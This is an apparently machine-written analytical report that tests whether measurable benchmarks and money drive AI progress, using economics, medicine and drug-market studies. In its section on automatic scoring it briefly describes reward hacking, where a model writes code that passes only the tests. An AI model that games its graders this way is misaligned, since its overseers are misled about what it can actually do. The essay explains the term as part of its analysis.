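# Do measurable benchmarks and commercial incentives drive rapid progress in AI?

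## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks go back to work on pattern recognition in the late 1950s, and they became a normal part of AI research after DARPA, the American military research agency, adopted them in the late 1980s. According to the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, chief executives now tell shareholders their companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Good results also seem to help sales. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that a system's rank on public leaderboards is correlated with its commercial adoption.

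A common argument in AI forecasting starts here. Developers can measure their success, success pays, and so progress should be rapid.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fields advance faster when the people in them can measure success clearly, cheaply and quickly.
2. Money draws talent and equipment to problems whose solution pays.
3. AI has such measures, and it has the money.
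4. AI should therefore advance fast.

The premise about measurement, which the economist Richard Nelson developed for technology in general, depends on feedback. Speech researchers funded by DARPA at first objected to being tested twice a year. According to the textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021), they began to evaluate themselves every hour once they had a shared test they could run themselves. A team with an hourly score can try a small change and keep it only if the score improves, while someone with a theory about diet has to wait years for one answer.

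The premise about money concerns where people choose to work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used both premises to explain why AI had become so much better at programming than at casual conversation, in an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. He said programming is easy to train on because a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas the quality of a piece of writing is hard to judge. He also said business customers value programming more, so the largest part of the developers' teams works on it.

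People who use the argument often switch between a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, benchmarks and commercial incentives help a field progress faster than it would without them. The strong version is that any field with both will advance fast. A single field that had both and made no progress for decades would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version isn't enough to forecast progress, because that also requires knowing how large the effect is and whether something else the field needs, such as data or computing power, is about to run short. The "verifier's law" proposed in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is close to the strong version. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. This is hard to refute because a defender can always explain a failure by claiming that the task was unsolvable.

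Several researchers outside forecasting rely on the premise about measurement. In *Pre-read*, a note for his students, Narayanan (2024) calls widely shared benchmarks a key to machine learning's rapid progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) credits AI's recent advance to three habits: sharing data, sharing code and competing on scored challenges. He thinks fields with only one or two of these habits move notably more slowly.

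Critics question different steps of the argument. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay otherwise open to the idea of fast progress, points out that climate science has temperature as a natural metric and AI has no equivalent, which puts the third premise in question. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting ideas at the centre of machine learning, objects to treating a marginal leaderboard gain as the unit of scientific value. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes benchmarks as both the main instrument for tracking AI and a failing one.

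### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses MNIST, one of the oldest popular benchmarks, as its example. The task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. A team trains its program on 60,000 images labelled with the right answers. The program then labels a held-out test set of 10,000 images that were not used in training. The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of digits the program gets right, and a public leaderboard ranks programs by their scores. The best methods now reach about 99.87 per cent, or 13 mistakes in 10,000.

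Holding images back matters because a program could simply store all 60,000 training images with their answers. It would score perfectly on those and be useless on the next envelope. Error on the held-out images, by contrast, estimates error on new ones. For a program f and n test images x₁ … xₙ with correct answers y₁ … yₙ, the measured error is

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. By the law of large numbers this average approaches the error that the program would make over endless new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that suffice for the step: the test images are independent of the program, they are independent draws from one unchanging population, and there are enough of them.

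That supports a conclusion about more digits of the same kind. Anyone who extends it to doctors' handwriting, or to reading in general, needs to supply further assumptions and defend them.

Under the Common Task Framework, a whole field works on the same task with the same public data, and the same automatic referee scores every team. According to statistical theory, the referee should keep the test set secret. But machine learning researchers mostly put their test sets on the internet, and developers train today's language models on text from the internet. This can cause contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, which breaks the condition of independence.

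Automatic scoring is now used to train AI systems as well as to compare them. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, describes this kind of training as the major new stage of 2025. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer (for example, by running code against its tests), and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is reinforcement learning, or RL. The result of each check is called a verifiable reward, and the simulated workplace or problem set in which the model practises, including its grader, is called an RL environment. Sometimes a model earns a high grade without doing the intended task, for instance by writing code that works only on the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

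### Three kinds of gain

"Progress" in this debate can mean a score gain (a higher result on a benchmark), a capability gain (greater ability on the tasks the benchmark stands for) or an economic gain (more output or income from using the system). If the argument starts from leaderboards and ends with a changed economy, it depends on all three gains occurring together, but each can occur without the next.

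A contestant can raise a benchmark score without making a program any better at the task. Suppose the task is to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the leaderboard shows results for only half of the test images. A contestant submits hundreds of lists of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50 per cent, and then submits the majority vote among them. The score on the visible half rises, but the score on the hidden half stays at about 50 per cent because the answers there are still random.

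A milder version of the same gap can appear even when developers act honestly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers, where language models struggle. A score may also rise without any change to the model because someone improved the harness, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test.

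Such cases lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like intelligence that no one can observe directly. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Validity can fail between any two of these. The team's 29 reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is weak support for treating higher scores as evidence of greater capability, though a benchmark without published evidence of validity may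 still be a good one.

Competition can make a test less valid over time. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. Goodhart's law generalises this, holding that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI, arguing that as developers tune their systems to a benchmark, the score increasingly reflects the tuning. The strength of this effect varies. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that after nearly a decade of fierce competition on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, its ranking of models largely held on other datasets. The accuracy figures did not carry over. A leaderboard can therefore correctly identify the better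 of two systems even if its percentages are a misleading measure of their ability.

Ability can also grow where no score records it. At 99.87 per cent on MNIST there is almost nothing left to gain, however good the next program is. This is saturation: the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made the idea precise. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s₁ − s₅, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap,

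√{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

with n the number of test items. (They use √n where textbooks have n, so that huge test sets do not dominate the results.) If R is the ratio, their index is exp(−R²), which nears 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. With 10,000 items and scores of 95 and 94 per cent the index comes to about 0.91, in the highest of their five bands. Five systems bunched at 30 per cent would also get a high value, but Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, since a new method may yet pull the field apart. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined showed saturation.

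The link between ability and economic gain is weaker still. In April 2026 Willison noted that the voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, gave April 2024 as the end of its knowledge and evidently ran on a much older and weaker model than the company's best. That same month, OpenAI's paid programming tool could restructure an entire code base in an hour, but people using voice mode had no access to that level of ability. Polling by the research institute Epoch AI also supports this, since people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), which summarises the polling, leaves open whether a given rise in scores translates into revenue. A system can also come into much wider use because its price fell, even if its ability is unchanged.

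### Rival explanations

If scores, ability and use have all risen in a field with good benchmarks and plenty of money, at least four other explanations would fit the same facts.

Cheaper computing may be another explanation for rapid progress. Karpathy calculated in January 2026 that OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on training its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and that he could now slightly exceed its result on a composite of 22 tests for about $73. Newer chips and better methods both contributed to that 600-fold fall. Benchmarks may well have helped with the methods, whose contribution is called algorithmic progress because they let a system reach the same performance with less computation. But faster general-purpose chips would have come without any AI leaderboard.

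New ideas might also have appeared without benchmarks, which would then have only measured the progress. Donoho argues nearly the opposite. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin and started the shift to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Donoho points to later work in which a quite different design matched AlexNet's improvement, and concludes that shared challenges would have led to a similar advance through some other method if AlexNet had never appeared. The inference is reasonable, but researchers built the alternative with years of hindsight, so it doesn't prove that anyone would have found it in 2012.

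His account of what followed AlexNet supports another rival explanation, that progress may attract money rather than the reverse. Thousands of hires at very high salaries and billions of dollars for computing came after AlexNet's win. Progress and money can also drive each other, in which case a simple correlation between spending and scores will overstate how much an extra dollar improves scores.

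The last rival explanation is selective memory. People who make the argument cite ImageNet but rarely cite benchmarks that failed to spur progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language, of which only 1,935 (51 per cent) had results from three or more dates. The most popular tenth of the language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest together. Even among benchmarks with enough results to trace a curve, only 460 of the 1,079 curves rose steadily, while 378 flattened early and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a jump. Neglected benchmarks show that creating a measure does not guarantee that researchers will compete on it, though they do not prove that the field stood still, since researchers may have tested the same ability elsewhere.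 Forecasters face a related bias when they assume that other tasks will improve as fast as those with benchmarks, because the tasks with benchmarks are disproportionately the ones that are easy to measure.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The history of other technologies can show whether fields with clear measures and large financial rewards have tended to advance faster, though these fields also differ from slower ones in many other ways. Medicine offers the closest parallels, and this report uses two of its terms. A surrogate endpoint is a quickly measured sign, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as survival. Market-size elasticity is the percentage change in innovation that follows a one per cent change in the size of its market.

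Trend data show how fast spending and scores rise and whether they rise together, but not whether one causes the other. Natural experiments give better evidence of causation. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the measures of progress or the money available in one field but not in a similar one, so researchers can compare the two, though the size of the effect may be different in AI. Auditors can estimate how much of a score gain reflects ability by rechecking test items and searching training data for leaked ones, but this does not show whether the benchmark sped up research. Field studies of people using AI at work give the most direct evidence of economic gain, but they usually take so long that newer systems have replaced the ones studied by the time the results appear.

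## Theories of why some fields advance faster than others

Economists have long asked why technology improves so unevenly. Computers have become vastly better since the 1960s, while it is hard to show that schools teach reading much better than they did a century ago. Some economists explain this by how easily people in a field can tell whether a change is an improvement, and others by how much money an improvement would earn. The argument that benchmarks and commercial incentives will drive rapid progress in AI draws on both explanations, usually without the conditions the economists attached to them.

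### Nelson's account of uneven progress

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) argues that differences in funding explain only part of why some fields advance faster than others. Funding does matter for certain tropical diseases, which drug companies have done little about because the patients are poor, and governments haven't made up for it. But many other problems remain unsolved even though anyone who solved them would make a fortune. When Nelson wrote, doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer, which are far more common.

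He then considers the science behind each technology. He and Edward Wolff had found that industries advance faster when their research draws on strong sciences. A designer with a good theory can rule out many bad designs before building anything. But this doesn't explain why some sciences are stronger than others.

Nelson proposes that a field develops a strong science because its technology lends itself to experiment, whereas people tend to suppose that good science makes experiments fruitful. Engineers who can change one thing, get a clear result and repeat it will build up reliable knowledge, which then helps them choose the next experiment.

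For this to work, researchers must be able to study the technology under controlled conditions, away from where people use it, as aircraft designers did with wind tunnels. Nelson calls this working off-line. Results in the wind tunnel must predict results in flight, so the design has to withstand the variations of real use, or its users must be able to shield it from them. Other people must also be able to reproduce the result, because technologies improve as many inventors build on earlier work. Some faults still appear only in use, so work in fast-moving fields alternates between the laboratory and practice.

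Benchmarks serve much the same purpose in AI as wind tunnels did in aircraft design. A team can use a held-out test set to judge a change without releasing a product, and other teams can run the same test. On Nelson's account, such quick, repeatable tests speed up useful progress only if performance on them predicts performance in use.

### Why medicine improved more than education

Nelson mainly compares medicine with education. Both are services to individuals, and both have attracted a lot of research. Medicine has improved enormously over 150 years, sometimes before anyone understood why a treatment worked. Sailors learned that limes prevent scurvy long before scientists discovered vitamins. They could learn this because almost anyone can drink lime juice as instructed, and because the effect hardly depends on other conditions on the ship. For many diseases, researchers can also try treatments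 on animals or in test tubes first.

A teaching method is much harder to define and evaluate. Two teachers who follow the same method may do quite different things in class, and the result depends on the other children in the room and on each child's life at home. Lasting effects may take years to appear. Researchers have repeatedly reported success in a laboratory school and then found it hard to reproduce elsewhere. Studies that compare many schools find solid correlations, for instance between pupils' results and their parents' income, but teachers can't learn from these what to do differently.

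Progress has also been uneven within medicine. Nelson mentions that medical research had shown little power against obesity, where researchers struggled to separate a treatment's effect from everything else in a patient's life. This is better evidence for his theory than the comparison with schools, because the same profession, with similar training and funding, did well on one problem and badly on another. The later success of weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide also fits his theory, since an injection is about as easy to specify as lime juice.

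Education suggests that a field needs more than a numerical score to advance quickly. American states were testing pupils' basic skills in the 1980s. Such a test shows how well a child reads, but it can't separate the effect of a new teaching method from the effects of the teacher and the child's home. According to Nelson's theory, rapid progress requires a measure that connects a change in method to a change in result. AI benchmarks usually provide one, though less reliably when a training run costs too much to repeat.

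Nelson described his essay as a very preliminary exploration. He chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, and he had no way to rate how easy it was to experiment in a field before looking at its progress. His lecture slides, *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, list indicators of good and bad performance among the things that a strong science provides, so clear measures may be partly a result of a field's progress rather than its cause. He also says in the slides that the criteria for good performance must be stable, which is a problem for AI because researchers keep replacing benchmarks as they saturate.

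Even if Nelson is right, his view supports only the weak version of the AI argument. He thinks a field must be able to experiment to build a strong applied science, but he says explicitly that this isn't enough.

### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, turned these ideas into advice for governments on which research to fund. Their article in *Nature* compares vaccination with teaching children to read. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists the rules, which in plainer words are:

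1. The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all of these. A vaccine largely prevents the disease by itself, so vaccination succeeds even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system" (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). The core of the technology is more than two centuries old and came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. Reading instruction has nothing comparable. No method has won lasting and general acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson see no compelling evidence that the teaching has become more effective, even over a century.

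The rule about criteria matters most for the AI argument. It adds to Nelson's earlier account that clear criteria not only help inventors see which version is better but also help people with different interests act together. Doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators don't need to share a theory of medicine to agree that a child hasn't caught measles. Vaccines have had opponents from the beginning, but Sarewitz and Nelson argue that the technology kept advancing partly because its effectiveness is hard to dispute and partly because later versions tended to address objections about risk.

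Shared benchmarks can have a similar effect on a research field, because a newcomer with an odd idea doesn't have to win an argument about theory if their program gets a better score. But this works only where people accept the criterion. Giving an essay a score out of 100, for example, won't stop readers from arguing about it.

Sarewitz's rules concern how soon and how reliably research succeeds. When a problem fails them, he said, governments should still expect research to produce basic knowledge and new approaches, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure.

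At least one recommendation based on the rules looks poor in hindsight. Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and, as Hill reports, concluded that research on removing carbon dioxide from the air would be more productive than research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become very cheap, while air capture is still small-scale and expensive. The price of solar electricity is a clear measure of progress, so the problem may be less with the rules than with judging which technologies satisfy them. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) later gave the rules a more limited role, using them to screen technologies within a longer selection process.

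### Demand and the size of the market

Demand-side theories explain differences in progress by how much inventions earn. For example, much of the cost of developing a drug is the same whether a thousand people or a million will take it, so a larger market offers a better return. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2001) used this idea to model which technologies an economy develops.

In Acemoglu's model, two opposing forces influence which technologies inventors develop. The market-size effect draws inventors towards technologies that many people can use, and the price effect draws them towards technologies for making scarce goods, which sell for more. If the number of college graduates rises, more people can use a tool designed for graduates, but the things graduates produce become cheaper. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy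 can use one kind of worker in place of another. If substitution is easy, prices fall only a little and the market-size effect is stronger. It can even be strong enough to raise graduates' wages relative to other workers' although there are more graduates. Acemoglu uses this to explain why technology favoured skilled workers in the decades before he wrote.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, gives the research side of the model a simple form. If S scientists work on a technology, the number of new kinds of machine they invent is

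N = η × S^(1/(1 − δ)).

Here η is how productive scientists in that field are, and δ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is how much they gain from working alongside one another. Doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of machines they invent if δ is 0, and quadruples it if δ is 0.5. When Acemoglu extends the model over time, past advances in a field make further advances easier, so an early lead can sustain itself.

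Nelson's and Acemoglu's theories fit together in this formula. Money affects S. Acemoglu takes η as given, while Nelson tries to explain why it is so much larger in some fields than in others. A forecaster who knows only that AI attracts a great deal of investment can therefore infer something about S, but not about η.

By the 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and people were citing them in debates about government policy. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included quite different kinds of influence. They also addressed different questions, so their results did not support one overall conclusion.

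A reader's summary on AcaWiki, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, lists further faults, including the selection of cases by outcome in some of the studies. Anyone who looks only at successful products will find demand behind nearly all of them, because products that nobody wanted didn't succeed. Studies of this kind can also confuse what makes an invention sell with what caused it to be invented. Demand obviously affects sales, but that doesn't show that it led to the invention.

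Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that both demand and supply are crucial. Their criticism applies less to Acemoglu, who defines market size precisely enough for others to test his predictions and cites studies in medicine, energy and other sectors that broadly agree with those predictions. It applies more to looser versions of the argument that commercial incentives drive AI progress. Businesses pay well for AI programming tools, but governments and insurers would also pay well for reliable earthquake forecasts, and nobody has been able to supply them.

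Money can also flow to products that don't work. Acemoglu notes that Americans in the 2010s spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. If buyers can't easily tell what works, companies in a large market can profit from selling whatever buyers believe works. This suggests that commercial incentives do more for progress when buyers also have good measures of what works.

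### How money and measurement work together

An example with invented numbers shows how money and measurement can strengthen each other. Suppose a laboratory tests n ideas for improving a product and keeps the one with the best score. More money lets it test more ideas, which raises n. Better measurement raises r, the correlation between an idea's score and its true merit, which ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

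Assume that the ideas are independent of one another and that score and merit follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An idea with a score of s then has an expected merit of r × s. Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is the score the winning idea will have on average. The expected true merit of the winner is therefore

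r × m(n).

| Ideas tested (n) | m(n) | Expected merit if r = 0.9 | Expected merit if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.16 |

A laboratory with a good test (r = 0.9) and 100 ideas can expect a merit of 2.26, while one with a poor test (r = 0.3) and 10,000 ideas can expect only 1.16. The second laboratory would have to test more than ten trillion ideas to catch up, because m(n) grows very slowly. Money is also worth more to the laboratory with the good test, because going from 100 ideas to 10,000 adds 1.21 to its expected merit but would add only 0.40 with the poor test.

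These figures assume normality. A wide search helps more than the table shows if a few ideas are far better than a bell curve would predict and the test can detect them. But it can do harm if a few ideas get very high scores by exploiting a flaw in the test, because the laboratory becomes more likely to find and choose one of them. The illustration also leaves out how researchers use each result to decide what to try next. This learning probably makes a good measure even more valuable.

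Drug companies may have run into this problem. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times, and the cost of testing collections of compounds has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) offers an explanation based on a model similar to the one above. They call the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters its predictive validity. They find that when good candidates are rare, a change of only 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

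The invented numbers give a similar result. With 100 ideas, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the expected merit from 0.75 to 1.00, slightly more than the laboratory would gain by testing ten times as many ideas. Scannell, Bosley and Hickman (2022) point out in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that developers can rarely measure such small changes in predictive validity. A company may therefore not notice that its tests have become worse.

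Drug developers usually check each stage of testing against the next, so a test on cells has to agree with later tests on animals. Scannell and Bosley show that the early test can agree well with the next stage and still not help find a drug that regulators will approve. AI developers could make the same mistake if they validated one benchmark against another and never compared either with practical use.

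Scannell and Bosley also suggest why predictive validity might decline. Once a laboratory model that predicts well has led to good drugs for a disease, researchers have little need for it, so the diseases that still lack a treatment are the ones with poor models. This is a hypothesis, and their calculations show only that such a decline could have outweighed the gains in chemistry. If something similar happens in AI, progress will slow as developers finish the tasks that have good automatic checks and move on to those that don't.

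### Rewarding the part of a job that has a score

People, unlike molecules, behave differently when they are being scored. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating. This resembles benchmark contamination in AI, where a model's training data includes the test questions.

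A numerical illustration, again with invented figures, makes the argument easier to follow. A teacher puts effort a into basic skills, which the test measures, and effort b into creative thinking, which it doesn't. She cares about her work, and each unit of effort on either task gives her satisfaction worth 1. The school then offers a bonus of s for each unit of a. Her effort costs her

½(a² + b²) + 0.5ab,

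where the last term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. She chooses the a and b that give her the most from (1 + s)a + b after subtracting this cost. At that point one more unit of effort on either task would cost exactly what it brings in:

a + 0.5b = 1 + s, and b + 0.5a = 1.

Solving the two equations gives a = (0.5 + s)/0.75 and b = (0.5 − 0.5s)/0.75.

| Bonus (s) | Effort on basic skills (a) | Effort on creative thinking (b) | Sum (a + b) | Product (a × b) |
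|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

If the benefits of the two kinds of teaching simply add up, each larger bonus in the table gives a better result. If each kind is useless without the other, their product is a better guide than their sum. By that measure, a small bonus still helps because it raises total effort, but a bonus of 0.5 gives the same result as no bonus, and a bonus of 1 reduces the value of the teaching to zero. Test results improve with each increase in the bonus, even when the value of the teaching falls.

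The effect of a bonus depends largely on whether the tasks compete for effort. If teaching basic skills made creative teaching easier, so that the cost formula had a minus sign before 0.5ab, a bonus of 1 would raise a from 2 to 3.33 and b from 2 to 2.67. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general rule that, with an exact measure of a, the best bonus equals the value of one more unit of a minus the value of the b it displaces. In the original example, each extra unit of a displaces half a unit of b, so the school would do better to offer no bonus if another unit of b is worth more than twice as much as another unit of a.

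They also prove a more extreme result for a builder whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no reward for finishing on time. This assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because otherwise the builder would do nothing for a fixed fee.

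In the model, rewarding AI benchmark scores can help or harm, depending on how work on benchmarks affects everything else that makes a system useful. Training an AI system to pass programming tests might also make it better at other kinds of reasoning, in which case rewarding the scores improves both. But if a team chases scores at the expense of reliability, and customers need both, the product can get worse while its scores rise. Work on benchmarks also competes for researchers' time with exploring ideas that don't yet score well.

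Sales can partly correct this, as the fast-food business suggests. Franchise owners pay the chain at most 10 per cent of their sales, while managers of similar restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that an owner who lets the restaurant run down bears the loss, whereas a manager on a sales bonus would not. An AI company is like the owner because it loses customers if its products disappoint them. However, a company that needs to impress investors before its next funding round may give more weight to benchmark scores.

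Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work so that one employee does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weaker ones. An AI company can organise its teams this way, but it would be harder for a research field in which everyone competes for places on the same leaderboard.

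## Markets and measurable outcomes in medicine and energy

A correlation between sales and new products can't show that larger markets cause innovation, because good products also create larger markets. Economists therefore look for natural experiments. Several of the most careful studies are about medicine, where public records show which products came out, when, and for which diseases.

### New drugs and the baby boom

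Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of America's baby boomers to study how market size affects drug innovation. Most boomers were under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the 1980s and 1990s, so the market for drugs that mainly young people use shrank and the market for those that mainly middle-aged people use grew.

Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. From a household survey of about 28,000 people a year between 1996 and 1998, they worked out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then calculated the potential market for category c in period t as

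M(c, t) = Σ u(c, a) × i(a, t),

where the sum runs over the age groups a, u is the share of income that group a spends on the category, and i is the group's total income. They held u constant over time, so a successful new drug could not enlarge its own measured market. Finally, they compared changes in M with the number of new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, approved between 1970 and 2000.

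| Type of new drug | Approvals, 1970–2000 | Increase in approvals when the potential market grows by 1% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 5,374 | 6.15% | 1.23 |
| Generics (copies of existing drugs) | 3,171 | 11.81% | 3.30 |
| Non-generics | 2,203 | 3.82% | 1.15 |
| New molecular entities | 442 | 3.54% | 1.19 |

The standard error measures each estimate's uncertainty, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. New molecular entities are the non-generic drugs whose active ingredient is new to the American market, so they come closest to what most people would call an invention.

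A market-size elasticity near 4 seems too high because it refers to the potential market, not the actual one. Between 1980 and 2000, actual use of the drugs in a category grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in its potential market. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that new drugs increased roughly in proportion to the actual market, an elasticity of about 1. However, this conversion weakens the design because it may bring back an effect their method was meant to exclude. They acknowledge that people may have used more drugs in the growing categories partly because companies had introduced more and better ones.

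The main estimates hardly change when Acemoglu and Linn control for public research funding or for the years of life lost to each disease. But when they exclude antibiotics, which the young use most, the estimate for non-generics falls to 1.72 with a standard error of 2.01, so the true value could easily be zero. The estimates also become too imprecise to be informative when the model allows each broad class of drugs its own trend over time.

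These figures describe how companies divide their research among diseases, because the calculation removes any change that affected all categories at once. When Acemoglu and Linn left such changes in, the estimate fell from 3.82 to 0.22 for non-generics and from 3.54 to 0.41 for new molecular entities. Other changes over those 30 years, such as in regulation, explain at least part of the drop. Even so, a growing market for one kind of drug may mostly draw research away from other kinds, in which case its growth would be weak evidence of how fast medicine as a whole advances.

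Acemoglu and Linn also include the difficulty of the science in their model. If δ is the productivity of each dollar of research on a disease, π the annual profit from having the best drug for it, and r the interest rate, then new drugs arrive at the rate

max(δ × π − r, 0).

A disease with a huge market still gets no research if δ is low enough. This agrees with Nelson's view that money can't make up for experiments that teach researchers little.

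### Sudden changes in vaccine policy

Populations age slowly, so the effect of ageing is hard to separate from other slow trends. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied sudden policy changes instead. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. A compensation fund announced in 1986 protected manufacturers from lawsuits over vaccines for polio, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, measles, mumps and rubella.

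The government wanted more people to receive existing vaccines, but each policy also made it more profitable to develop a better one. Finkelstein found no sign that companies had increased their research in anticipation of the policies. She compared clinical trials that began between 1983 and 1999 for the six affected diseases (counting diseases that share a combined vaccine as one) with those for 26 others.

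Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, relative to the other diseases, and the increase lasted through the end of the data. Approvals also rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years. Finkelstein got similar results with several different comparison groups. The sample of six diseases is small, and the response was uneven, with almost no change in trials for measles, mumps and rubella.

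The extra money had no clear effect on earlier stages of research. Finkelstein found no significant increase in animal testing or patent applications, though her data on animal tests were less reliable and most basic vaccine research never leads to a patent. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research in the decade after Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs in 2006. Acemoglu and Linn found no significant link between patents and the size of the American market, but they did find a link with the combined market of the United States, western Europe and Japan.

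These findings suggest that larger markets mainly encourage companies to develop ideas from existing research. If so, companies could respond less to a growing market once they have used up those ideas, unless someone else pays for basic research.

### Why the estimates differ

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much lower elasticity, averaging 0.23 across drug classes. They used sales records from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 and counted new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient). To exclude the effect of new drugs on sales, they used only the part of each market's revenue predicted by population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases.

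With an elasticity of 0.23, doubling the revenue in a class of drugs would lead to only about 17 per cent more new drugs. Dubois and colleagues calculate that one additional drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over its lifetime. That figure is plausible because they put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion and assume that production, distribution and marketing take about half of revenue.

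They contrast their result with Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4 and call the difference more than an order of magnitude. Much of the difference comes from comparing actual revenue with the potential market. Acemoglu and Linn's figure for non-generics is about 0.94 after the conversion described above, but the conversion factor is very uncertain (4.06, with a standard error of 1.60). If the errors in the two numbers are independent, a rough 95 per cent range for the converted elasticity runs from almost 0 to almost 2. That range includes their estimate of 0.23, so the two studies may not disagree.

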